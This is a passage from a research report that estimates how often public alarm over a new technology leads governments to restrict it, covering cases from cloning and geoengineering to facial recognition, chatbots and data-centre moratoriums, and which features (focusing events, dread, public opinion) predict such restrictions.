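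At Parliament's request, plants that tolerate weedkillers or produce their own insecticide cannot enter the lighter category, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The crops that caused the original alarm had these traits. The European Commission says the regulation will apply from 17 July 2028, and until then gene-edited plants remain under the old rules.

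### Human cloning and edited embryos

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned an adult sheep, Dolly. People immediately asked whether someone would clone a human being, and President Clinton called the idea "morally unacceptable". *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed 30 countries. Five had laws from before Dolly that prohibited reproductive cloning (creating a cloned baby), and another 18 had since passed a ban or temporary ban, for a total of 23, or 77%.

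Only four of the 18 laws date from 1997 or 1998, and the median year is 2002, five years after the announcement. The survey lists the laws in force in 2004, so a few countries may have had earlier bans that it does not show. In November 2001 a British court ruled that the law on embryos did not cover Dolly's method, and Parliament banned reproductive cloning less than three weeks later.

The 77% figure applies only to countries for which Pattinson and Caulfield could find reliable information, and many of those were wealthy democracies. Worldwide counts give a much lower share:

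- Around the time of their survey, the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* cited a UNESCO figure of fewer than 30 bans among 191 states, or at most 15%.
- The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies* gives about 46 countries, or 24% of today's UN members.
- Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences* reports more than 50, from a United Nations University study.

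The counts differ partly because they were made at different times and partly because researchers disagree about what qualifies as a prohibition. China, for example, prohibited reproductive cloning through ministry rules rather than a law. The choice of countries matters more, since the rate is 77% on one list and 24% on another. No country in the survey expressly permitted reproductive cloning, so the remaining governments had mostly either not yet addressed it or seen no need to.

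The United States still has no general federal ban on cloning. Clinton sent Congress a bill in 1997, but it found no sponsor, according to BioWorld's *Dolly, FDA Reform Keep Biotech In Congressional Spotlight*. The House of Representatives passed bills to ban it in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate did not act on either. As many as 17 states have passed their own bans.

Hardly anyone in Congress defended cloning babies. The main obstacle to a ban was disagreement over research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo for its stem cells and never implant it. Many opponents of abortion wanted to ban both kinds of cloning, while supporters of medical research would accept only a ban on cloning babies. Spivak and colleagues give four likely reasons Congress failed to pass a ban: this disagreement, a lack of demand for cloning, general dislike of regulation and a sincere belief that cloning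 should stay legal.

The same dispute prevented a worldwide treaty. France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations in 2001, but after four years the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which passed by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. UNESCO reopened the question in 2008 and dropped it in 2011. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) found more support for a ban at UNESCO in 2015 but no practical progress. Governments can therefore agree almost unanimously that one use of a technology is wrong and still fail to ban it together because they disagree about a related use.

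Congress found it much easier to limit spending. Since 1996 its annual budget laws have included the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, which forbids federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, including cloned ones. Congress later used the same method on edited embryos. In April 2015 Chinese scientists reported the first attempt to edit the genes of human embryos, and that December a provision in the budget law barred the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. No clinic can legally start one without the FDA's permission, so the provision works as a level 3 ban. It passed that quickly because it was part of a law that Congress needed to keep the government running. Such provisions expire with each budget, but Congress has kept renewing this one.

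The US government unintentionally stopped federally funded research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF). From 1979, scientists needed approval from a federal ethics board to use federal money for this research. The board soon lost its own funding, but the rule stayed in force until 1993. Spivak and colleagues call the result a de facto moratorium. Clinics continued to offer IVF privately throughout, although prominent ethicists had called for Congress to intervene.

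The absence of cloned babies does not show that bans on human cloning were unnecessary. Cloning animals often failed or produced sick offspring, many countries and states had made human cloning a crime, and the FDA said it would require permission for any attempt. Any of these might have been enough to deter people. Spivak and colleagues are therefore too confident when they conclude that Congress did well not to ban cloning early because the feared abuses never happened and the market served in place of a ban.

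### Risky pathogen research and mirror life

Some scientists alter viruses to learn how a pandemic might begin, and critics fear that such work could cause one. In January 2012, after an outcry over two studies of bird flu, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. The US government acted later. In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. Nobody fell ill, but the incidents made an accident easier to imagine.

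In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and asked scientists already doing such work to pause it. NIH later exempted about half of the 21 projects affected. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a review of risky proposals before funding, which moved the policy from level 3 back to level 2.

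The Covid-19 pandemic renewed attention to the subject because some people suspected that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that ended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in China and other "countries of concern". It also suspended federally funded work of this kind in the United States until the White House issued a new policy. NIH told scientists to check their grants, and over the summer it flagged or suspended dozens of projects. The order set a 120-day deadline for the new policy, but the White House had not issued one when the deadline passed in September 2025.

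Both pauses covered only research that depended on federal grants. A company or foundation could legally have paid for the same experiments, and the 2025 order asked officials to draw up a strategy for research without federal funding. Such pauses fit best at level 3 of the five-level scale, a ban on some users. The two pauses were effective because the government paid for most of this research.

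The alarm over mirror life is at a much earlier stage. Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody can make them yet. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such organisms could cause unprecedented harm, and urged researchers not to create them and funders not to pay for the work. Some signatories had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. Scientists discussed limits at a series of conferences in 2025, and a UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

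No government banned the creation of mirror life in the year after the warning. It is too early to count this as a case where alarm led to no restriction, because the signatories expected that making a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade. The closest parallel is the 1974 pause, though the scientists in 1974 wanted to resume their work, unlike those who warned about mirror bacteria.

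### Geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Opponents fear that it could disrupt rainfall or give governments an excuse not to cut emissions. Two cancelled experiments are often cited as examples of successful restraint, but no government banned either.

In September 2011, British researchers on the geoengineering project SPICE announced a test that would pump water through a hose held up by a balloon. The project's funders postponed the test within weeks, and more than 50 organisations eventually signed a letter against it. The team cancelled the test in 2012. Its lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest, because some of the engineers had applied for a patent. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) therefore gives public pressure less weight in this case.

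Harvard's SCoPEx project planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing any particles. That February, the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups demanded that Harvard stop. The project's advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Harrison estimates, from a few hours of research, that protest made the cancellation 30 to 60 percentage points more likely. Both cancellations count as voluntary pauses.

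In 2022 a US start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons in Mexico, each carrying less than ten grams of sulphur, to sell credits for the cooling. Mexico's government announced a ban on such experiments in January 2023, soon after the flights became news. Tennessee banned geoengineering in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Florida's law allows fines of up to $100,000. Many supporters of the state laws believed that aircraft were already spraying chemicals in secret, a claim for which there is no evidence.

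These are level 5 acts, but they disrupted almost nothing, since hardly anyone in these places was using the technology. In a count of bans, Tennessee's law would count the same as Germany's closure of its reactors. By contrast, a British government agency agreed in 2025 to fund small outdoor experiments.

Companies had little to gain from geoengineering, although AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only a thousandth of that. The benefit would be spread across the world, and a company that paid for the cooling particles could not charge everyone for cooler weather. One start-up, Make Sunsets, had raised $750,000, and mainly university scientists lost out when a project stopped. People therefore resisted a smaller temptation than the estimate suggests. The commercial stakes may be growing, as another start-up, Stardust, raised $60 million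 in 2025.

### Restrictions by country

| Alarm | Government | Strongest act | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | United States | Prohibited a few experiments in federally funded laboratories, 1976 | 3 |
| Recombinant DNA | Cambridge, Massachusetts | Moratorium on riskier experiments, 1976–1977 | 3 |
| GM crops | European Union | Approved no new crops, 1998–2004 | 3 (de facto) |
| GM crops | Austria, Luxembourg | Banned an approved maize, 1997 | 4 |
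| GM crops | United States | Approvals for some products; labels later | 2 |
| Reproductive cloning | 23 of 30 countries surveyed | Permanent or temporary ban by 2004 | 3 |
| Reproductive cloning | United States | No general federal ban; bans in up to 17 states | 3 (states only) |
| Pregnancies with edited embryos | United States | FDA may not consider applications, since 2015 | 3 |
| Risky pathogen research | United States | Funding pauses, 2014–2017 and from 2025 | 3 |
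| Mirror life | None by the end of 2025 | Warnings from scientists | None |
| Solar geoengineering | Mexico | Announced a ban on experiments, 2023 | 5 |
| Solar geoengineering | Tennessee, Florida, Louisiana | Bans, 2024–2025 | 5 |

Cloning is at level 3 because the bans cover only human reproductive cloning, and breeders still clone polo ponies. If human reproductive cloning were counted as a separate technology, it would be at level 5.

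Fear of future harm was enough for some governments to act. The table can't show how often it is enough, because these technologies are famous partly for the controversies they caused. The history by Spivak and colleagues gives a slightly fairer sample, since it covers how Congress responded to four biomedical breakthroughs (recombinant DNA, IVF, cloning and stem cells), whether or not it restricted them. Congress banned none of the four but restricted federal funding for embryo research connected with three, so the rate is 0% for bans and 75% for funding limits. Adding edited embryos, the newer case that prompted the study, raises the rate for bans to 20%.

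Early restrictions were most common where few people had money at stake. Human cloning had no commercial market, the pathogen studies depended on grants, and Mexico had no geoengineering industry to protect. Governments were more reluctant to restrict products that many people already used. Europe kept importing GM soy, and the United States left GM crops on the market. But low financial stakes did not guarantee a ban, and Congress failed to pass bills to ban human cloning.

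When a technology is young and the commercial stakes are small, its researchers also tend to be few, to know one another, and to depend on universities and public funders, who dislike controversy. Any of these conditions could explain why early pauses worked. Harrison infers that the best time for protests against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still led the research. Companies now pay to train frontier models, so a government could not stop the training by withholding grants, as the United States did with pathogen research. It would need a new law or a regulator with standing authority.

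## Digital technologies and particular uses of AI

Companies rather than universities develop most digital technology, and millions of people may be using a product before any government has studied it. Several of the best-known digital scares led to almost no binding restrictions. Lists of bans leave these cases out, so a base rate calculated only from such lists would overstate how often public alarm leads to restriction.

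### Phones, games and "technopanics"

In January 1993 a Florida man, David Reynard, said on the television programme *Larry King Live* that a mobile phone had caused his wife's fatal brain tumour. Shares in phone companies fell. A court dismissed Reynard's lawsuit in 1995, but the worry lasted for decades. In 2011 the cancer agency of the World Health Organization (WHO) classified the radio waves from phones as "possibly carcinogenic". A WHO-commissioned review published in 2024 found no link between phone use and brain cancer.

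In 1996 US regulators limited how much phone radiation a user's body may absorb, and phones had to meet the limit to be sold (level 2). San Francisco passed a law in 2010 requiring shops to display each phone's radiation level, but dropped it in 2013 after the industry sued. A few European governments went further. Belgium banned the sale of phones designed for children under seven, and France banned Wi-Fi in nursery rooms for children under three. In September 2023 France also suspended sales of the iPhone 12 because it exceeded the limit for a phone held in the hand, and Apple fixed the problem with a software update.

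The French order affected one three-year-old phone model for a few weeks, and no government tried to stop people using mobile phones. A dataset that recorded only the strongest action taken by any government would still put mobile phones at level 4, the same as the Boeing 737 MAX.

In the same year as Reynard's interview, American politicians alarmed by violent video games held Senate hearings on *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game. The industry responded with its own age ratings. In 2005 California banned the sale of violent games to minors, with fines of up to $1,000, but courts blocked the law before it took effect. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck it down by seven votes to two. The majority held that games are protected speech, like books and films, and that California had not shown that violent games cause minors to act aggressively.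 Two of the seven objected only to the law's vagueness and left open whether a better-drafted one could survive.

Other governments had no such obstacle, and Venezuela banned violent games altogether in 2010. California's legislature did respond to the alarm by passing a law, which would be included as a level 3 restriction in a count of laws passed but not in a count of laws in force.

Adam Thierer, a policy researcher who favours light regulation, calls episodes like these "technopanics", meaning intense public and political reactions to new media or technology, especially when young people use it. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), he traces them to generational differences, nostalgia, journalists' preference for bad news and groups that benefit from fear, and argues that people usually adapt. In 2006, for example,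 fear of sexual predators on MySpace led the US House of Representatives to vote 410 to 15 for a bill that would have made many schools and libraries block social networks, but the Senate never passed it.

Thierer argues against precaution and thinks education and adaptation usually work better than bans. He chose examples in which he considers the fears exaggerated, so they cannot show how often alarm fades without a law.

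### Facial recognition

San Francisco was the first US city to stop its own departments using facial recognition, in May 2019. By the end of 2021 at least 21 cities and counties had adopted bans, with five in California, seven in Massachusetts and nine elsewhere. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) counted about two dozen restrictions, including those by states. The United States has roughly 22,500 municipalities and counties, so about 0.1% adopted a ban, though these included Boston, Minneapolis and New Orleans. The clusters in California and Massachusetts suggest that neighbours copied one another.

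Nearly all the bans applied to city agencies, chiefly the police. Portland, Oregon, was unusual in also barring private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public. Even narrow bans covered uses that lawmakers had not meant to prohibit. San Francisco amended its law within months because the original wording applied to city employees' iPhones, which unlock by scanning a face.

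Two of the 21 bans ended soon afterwards. New Orleans let its police use facial recognition again in 2022, about 18 months after banning it, and Baltimore allowed its ban to expire that December. Virginia, which had nearly banned police use, also began allowing it under certain conditions. Supporters of these changes often cited rising crime. Some police forces got around the remaining bans. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run searches for them.

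IBM, Amazon and Microsoft voluntarily stopped or paused sales of facial recognition to US police in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd.

The European Union considered a much broader restriction on facial recognition than it adopted. A draft policy paper leaked in January 2020 included the option of a three-to-five-year ban on its use in public places, but the European Commission dropped the idea. The EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, bans companies from collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build databases. It also bans police from identifying people in public in real time, except to find missing people and trafficking victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in serious crimes. Police need authorisation from a court or independent authority, though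 in an emergency they can request it within 24 hours of starting. Searching recorded footage remains legal under stricter conditions, and people can still unlock their phones with their faces. These restrictions are at level 3.

### Social media for children

Australia's Parliament passed its under-16 social media law in November 2024, about a week after the government introduced it. The law took effect on 10 December 2025. It requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from holding accounts and allows fines of up to A$49.5 million for those that do not. Children and parents face no penalty.

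Platforms had deactivated more than 4.7 million accounts by January 2026, according to 柳 (2026) in *社媒禁令1年了，澳大利亚孩子放下手机了吗？*. Meta alone removed 1,536,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). But one child can hold several accounts and open new ones. Three months after the law took effect, a survey by Australia's online safety regulator found that more than 80% of children aged 10 to 15 were still using restricted platforms. After six months, the figure was 85% for those aged 12 to 15, according to a study described by Stanciuc (2026) in *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*.

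Compliance seems to have fallen over time. 柳 cites a University of Chicago study in which about a quarter of underage users obeyed the ban in the first months, but only 6% did by mid-2026. Researchers at two Australian universities surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 after the ban. According to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), 57 had lost an account, 105 had kept or created one, and daily use was similar to that of a group surveyed in 2024. The sample is small and the 2024 survey covered different teenagers, but the larger surveys had similar findings.

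Other governments copied the law before anyone knew whether it worked. *호주發 '청소년 SNS 금지' 전 세계 확산… 실효성 논란은 여전* (이, 2026) describes similar rules spreading through Europe, Asia and South America. France enacted a minimum age of 15, according to *Which Countries Are Banning Social Media for Kids?* (Park, 2026). Malaysia and Denmark announced plans in late 2025, and Indonesia announced restrictions for under-16s in March 2026. Brazil's milder rule, in force since March 2026, requires platforms to link the accounts of under-16s to a parent's. This is a condition of use, which is closer to level 2.

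Australia's law counts as a clear level 3 restriction in a forecast of whether governments will act, and it spread quickly. So far, however, it has been close to a failure at stopping children from using social media. American states have had more trouble than Australia getting such laws into force. In 2025 federal judges struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parental consent for minors' accounts, on the same constitutional ground as in the video game case.

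### Cancelled government systems

Governments also use AI, and they sometimes abandon their own systems. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) identified 61 cases where public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States cancelled or paused an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or supports official decisions about people. For each case, they examined what the system did, how it came to be cancelled or paused, and what part outside criticism played.

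Some agencies concluded that the software did not work well enough. Others stopped using it after lawsuits, investigations by oversight bodies or civil society campaigns. The lawyers Whittaker and Taylor summarise the reasons as failure to meet goals, serious harm and caution about the systems. Redden and colleagues also found that challenging a system takes a great deal of work once an agency is using it.

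The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine personal records and flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. Campaign groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme wrongly calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. The government ended it only after years of complaints and legal challenges, and agreed to refund or cancel debts worth more than A$1.7 billion.

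Redden and colleagues looked only for cancelled systems, so their study does not show what share of all systems were cancelled. The number of systems in use is certainly far larger than the 61 they found, since US federal agencies alone listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in 2024. But many of those uses are mundane and never alarmed anyone, so dividing 61 by the number in use would not show how often public alarm leads to cancellation.

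Most of the 61 would also fall outside a count of restrictions. An agency that drops its own software is acting as a customer, and other agencies and companies can still buy the same product. The SyRI ruling is different because a court imposed it on an unwilling government.

### Chatbots, nudification apps and classrooms

On 31 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Italy's data protection authority announced an order immediately barring the company from processing Italian users' data. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting Italians' personal data to train its models, that ChatGPT gave false information about people, and that nothing kept children from using it. It also cited a recent leak of some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy.

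The authority then listed the changes it wanted. OpenAI published more information about its use of data, gave people a way to object to that use and added an age check for Italian users. Service resumed on 28 April, after 28 days. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that output by Italian users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, and that more people used tools that disguise their location.

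All 27 EU members had the same data protection law, and several opened inquiries into ChatGPT, but only one (4%), Italy, suspended it. The Italian authority had also acted against Replika, a companion chatbot, that February.

Later national blocks followed a similar course. South Korea stopped new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025 over its handling of personal data and allowed them again in April. In January 2026 users of xAI's chatbot Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok and restored access within about a month, after promises of better safeguards. In each case officials used existing powers against one product, as regulators do when they ground an aircraft, and the company could return to the market by changing the product.

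The Grok scandal had a longer-lasting effect in Europe. The EU was already amending its AI Act, and the alarm led members of the European Parliament to push for a ban on apps that turn photographs of real people into sexual images. The amendment came into force in July 2026, and the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply that December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The amendment otherwise gave AI companies more time, postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

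School authorities have changed direction more than once. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023 and lifted the block that May, when its chancellor said the city had overlooked the technology's potential. In September 2026 it banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (Education Week, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, 2026). These are the two largest school districts in the United States. The bans count as level 3, limited by age group and place, and do not stop pupils from using chatbots at home.

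### Data centres

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, which have faced more binding restrictions than any other part of the industry. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) lists 222 local and state measures in 30 US states up to April 2026. About 207 cover data centres, about 40 cover cryptocurrency mining, 16 cover battery storage, 8 cover solar farms and 3 cover wind farms. Many measures cover more than one of these.

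The paper's abstract describes all 222 as enacted, but a later section says "enacted or proposed". The status figures on the website of *Moratorium Nation* (2026) resolve the difference:

| Status in April 2026 | Measures |
|---|---|
| In force | 148 |
| Replaced, expired or rescinded | 50 |
| Pending or proposed | 24 |

Governments had therefore adopted 198 pauses. Most run for six to twelve months, and the median length is 365 days among the 154 whose texts state one. Officials generally use the time to write rules on issues such as noise, water and electricity. Mason, Michigan, lifted its 90-day pause after less than five weeks because it had finished its new zoning rules. DeKalb County, Georgia, began a 100-day pause in July 2025 and has extended it several times.

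The pace rose very quickly, with Bommarito placing 59 of the 213 dated measures in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. The true total is probably higher, because many small townships do not publish their records. Moratorium Nation's *Known gaps and limitations* calls the dataset a "lower bound" and warns against treating it as a probability sample. Like any list of bans, it omits communities that objected to a data centre but still got one.

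Some places have gone beyond a pause. Groton, Connecticut, followed a one-year moratorium with a ban on data centres larger than 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums*. Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban by 86% to 14% in June 2026, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures to restrict data centres on ballots in ten states that November, and Bloomberg's finding that only one town voted in favour of data centres. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reports that a campaign group backed changes to the charters of ten Ohio cities and villages, and all ten passed. Opponents choose where to collect signatures, so these votes overstate hostility to data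 centres in the country as a whole.

State governments have been much slower. Legislators had introduced moratorium bills in 15 states by mid-2026, according to a memo from the North Dakota Legislature (2026). Two legislatures passed one. Maine's bill would have paused data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026), Mills would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project at a former paper mill. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul had still not decided on it in September (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*).

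Meanwhile, on 14 July, Hochul signed an executive order that made New York the first state with a statewide moratorium on large data centres. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the order suspends certain state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. It exempts those used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care, and does not affect local permits or applications that were already complete. The pause ends when the state finishes an environmental review. Hochul expected that to take about a year, but the order contains no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

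With one statewide moratorium, the rate is 2% among all fifty states, or 7% among the fifteen that considered a bill. Both figures could soon be out of date, since the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause, according to Ruddock.

Data centres are an exception to the pattern seen with cloning and geoengineering, where governments acted early because little money was at stake. Companies have announced more than $1 trillion of spending on data centres. Nearby residents, however, get the noise and perhaps higher electricity bills, while a very large facility may employ only 50 to 150 people once it is running. Local officials answer to those residents and already control land use, so they need no new law to restrict construction. Where they lack the authority to impose a pause, even strong opposition may not produce one. Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data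 centre market, concluded that state law did not allow a pause and instead required each new project to apply for special approval.

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that these measures will not slow the national build-out. Developers can move a project to the next county, though this becomes harder as more counties adopt pauses. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. None of the measures limits what a company may train in the data centres it already has.

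### Restrictions on a use, a place, a user or a company

| Technology | Who or what the restriction covered | What remained legal |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | City agencies; real-time police searches in the EU | Unlocking phones; most private use |
| Social media | Children under 15 or 16 | Accounts for everyone older |
| Chatbots | One company's product, usually for weeks | Competing chatbots |
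| Image generators | Sexual images of real people, in the EU | Other AI-generated images |
| Generative AI in schools | Pupils in two US districts | Use at home |
| Data centres | New construction in particular places | Existing data centres |

As with cloning, the pattern depends partly on how broadly one defines the technology. A nudification app could count as a technology in its own right, in which case the EU has halted it. Either way, image generators are still on sale and most of their users are unaffected.

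China is the strongest counterexample. In 2021 it banned cryptocurrency mining and declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal, citing financial risk and energy use. This was a level 5 action against a large industry, as China had hosted about three-quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining in 2019. China also banned the sale of video game consoles from 2000 to 2014 because of worries about their effect on young people, although gamers switched to computers or bought smuggled consoles. A government that faces no elections and controls its courts can evidently impose a halt that would be far harder to achieve in the United States.

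Even governments with such power cannot always enforce their restrictions. Bitcoin mining in China appeared to fall to zero in the summer of 2021, but by January 2022 the country again had about a fifth of the world total, much of it presumably hidden. Other miners moved abroad, many to the United States, and worldwide mining had recovered by the end of 2021.

Democratic governments risk a backlash if they take away something that most voters use. In September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp, because they had not registered with the government. Police killed at least 19 people in the protests that followed, which were also about corruption. The government lifted the block within days, and the prime minister resigned. The case does not belong in the base rate, because Nepal was enforcing a registration rule rather than responding to public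 alarm. But it suggests why governments prefer to restrict children, single companies or planned buildings.

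## Which features went with government intervention

The risk of angering voters is one of several features that might explain why some alarms led to restrictions and others did not. Nepal's government, for example, blocked platforms that many voters used, while Australia's restricted people too young to vote. A forecaster can use such a feature to adjust a base rate only if it was more common among alarms that led to restrictions than among those that did not.

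### How a feature changes a base rate

Suppose that 10% of alarms end in a restriction, and that a feature appears in 60% of those alarms and in 20% of the others. Out of 100 alarms, 10 end in a restriction and 6 of them have the feature. Of the other 90, 18 have it. The feature is therefore present in 24 alarms, of which 6, or 25%, end in a restriction. In terms of odds,

odds with the feature = starting odds × (share of restricted cases with it ÷ share of other cases with it).

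The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 3, so the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is again a 25% chance. If the feature is absent, the chance falls to 4 in 76, or about 5%. A feature that appears in 60% of both groups has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds, even if it was present in many famous bans.

Suppose that a second feature has the same two percentages. If the two features occur independently of each other, both among the restricted cases and among the rest, the odds can be multiplied by three again, which gives 1:1, or 50%. If the second feature is present in the same 24 alarms as the first, the chance is still 25%. Most real features overlap in part. If the second one appeared in 80% of the 6 restricted cases that have the first, and in 60% of the 18 unrestricted cases that do, the chance would be 31%.

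Researchers seldom know these percentages, because most studies of a feature begin with cases in which it seemed to matter.

### Focusing events

A focusing event, in the political scientist Thomas Birkland's standard definition, is sudden and fairly rare, causes or reveals harm to a particular place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). It exposes a failure of existing policy and briefly gives people who already have a proposal an audience. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated debate in their field. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, for example, ended a long deadlock in Congress and led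 to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

An issue can reach the political agenda without leading to a restriction. DeLeo and colleagues note that many disasters mobilise hardly anyone, and that laws passed afterwards often just give existing programmes more money. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but seldom change policy, partly because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. After Fukushima, 36 of 43 governments adopted no restriction within two years. European governments, however, restricted genetically modified crops even though there had been no accident involving them.

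Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get. If forecasters apply the label only to events that changed policy, they will find a focusing event behind many restrictions and almost none elsewhere, and the resulting likelihood ratio will be huge but useless for forecasting. The definition has to rely on facts available at the time, such as the number of deaths or the amount of news coverage in the first week.

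AI Impacts found that opponents of nuclear power and of vaccine challenge trials still cite scandals and disasters, including Fukushima and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. It could not tell how much these events had turned people against the technologies, rather than just giving opponents a memorable example.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

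In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people in Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine scales. The scales included whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether it kills many at once. Two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the pattern in the ratings. Dread goes with catastrophic and fatal consequences, and unfamiliarity goes with risks that are new, delayed or poorly understood. Slovic wrote in *Perception of risk* (1987) that the more people dread a hazard, the more they want it strictly regulated.

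Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of risks had barely changed in 35 years, and dread had become more important. Participants gave the least risky item on their list a 10 and scored the others relative to it. Nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people.

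The sample is small, but the main limitation is that these studies measure what people feel rather than what governments do. Handguns had the highest average risk score, 77, yet Americans can still buy them. Conversely, Australia's social media law restricted a familiar product that parents used every day.

### Alarms that feed on themselves

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, asked why hazards that experts consider minor often cause great public concern. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein gave one answer in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of examples. News reports supply examples, people talk about them, and the talk encourages more reports. Some people come to believe in the danger because many others seem to. Others doubt it but keep quiet to avoid appearing callous. Campaigners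 who understand this process can start it deliberately, and politicians then face a demand for action that few people have examined for themselves.

One example is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In February 1989 a television programme presented it as a cause of cancer in children, and parents stopped buying apples. The manufacturer withdrew Alar from food crops within months, while the EPA was still preparing a ban. A strict count of government acts would therefore class the case as a voluntary withdrawal, even though the alarm was very successful.

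The scare over mobile phones also began on television and concerned cancer, but people kept buying phones. Alarm that feeds on itself can evidently fade without a restriction. It can also start from a correct warning, so its spread does not show that the danger is imaginary.

Kuran and Sunstein's account is most useful to forecasters as a warning about double counting. During a cascade, heavy news coverage, worried poll answers and speeches in parliament are largely the same piece of evidence. A forecaster who treats them as three separate reasons to expect a restriction repeats the mistake that turned 25% into 50%.

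### Public opinion

In *Affluence and influence* (2012) and a later article with Benjamin Page, the political scientist Martin Gilens tested how often the US government does what most voters want. He collected survey questions about 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. When a narrow majority favoured a change, it happened about 30% of the time. When the majority was around 80%, it happened about 43% of the time. The odds of a change were therefore only about 1.8 times as high with the larger majority.

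Gilens and his co-author went further and argued that average citizens have little or no influence of their own. Once they took account of what affluent people and interest groups wanted, the opinions of people on middle incomes made almost no difference. That conclusion has many critics:

- Bashir (2015) argued, partly from a simulation, that their method tends to miss the influence of average citizens. Gilens and Page published a reply.
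- Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, re-examined how often rich and middle-income Americans get their way. The two groups agree on more than 90% of issues, and when they disagree the rich win only slightly more often, according to Washington Monthly's *to influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016).
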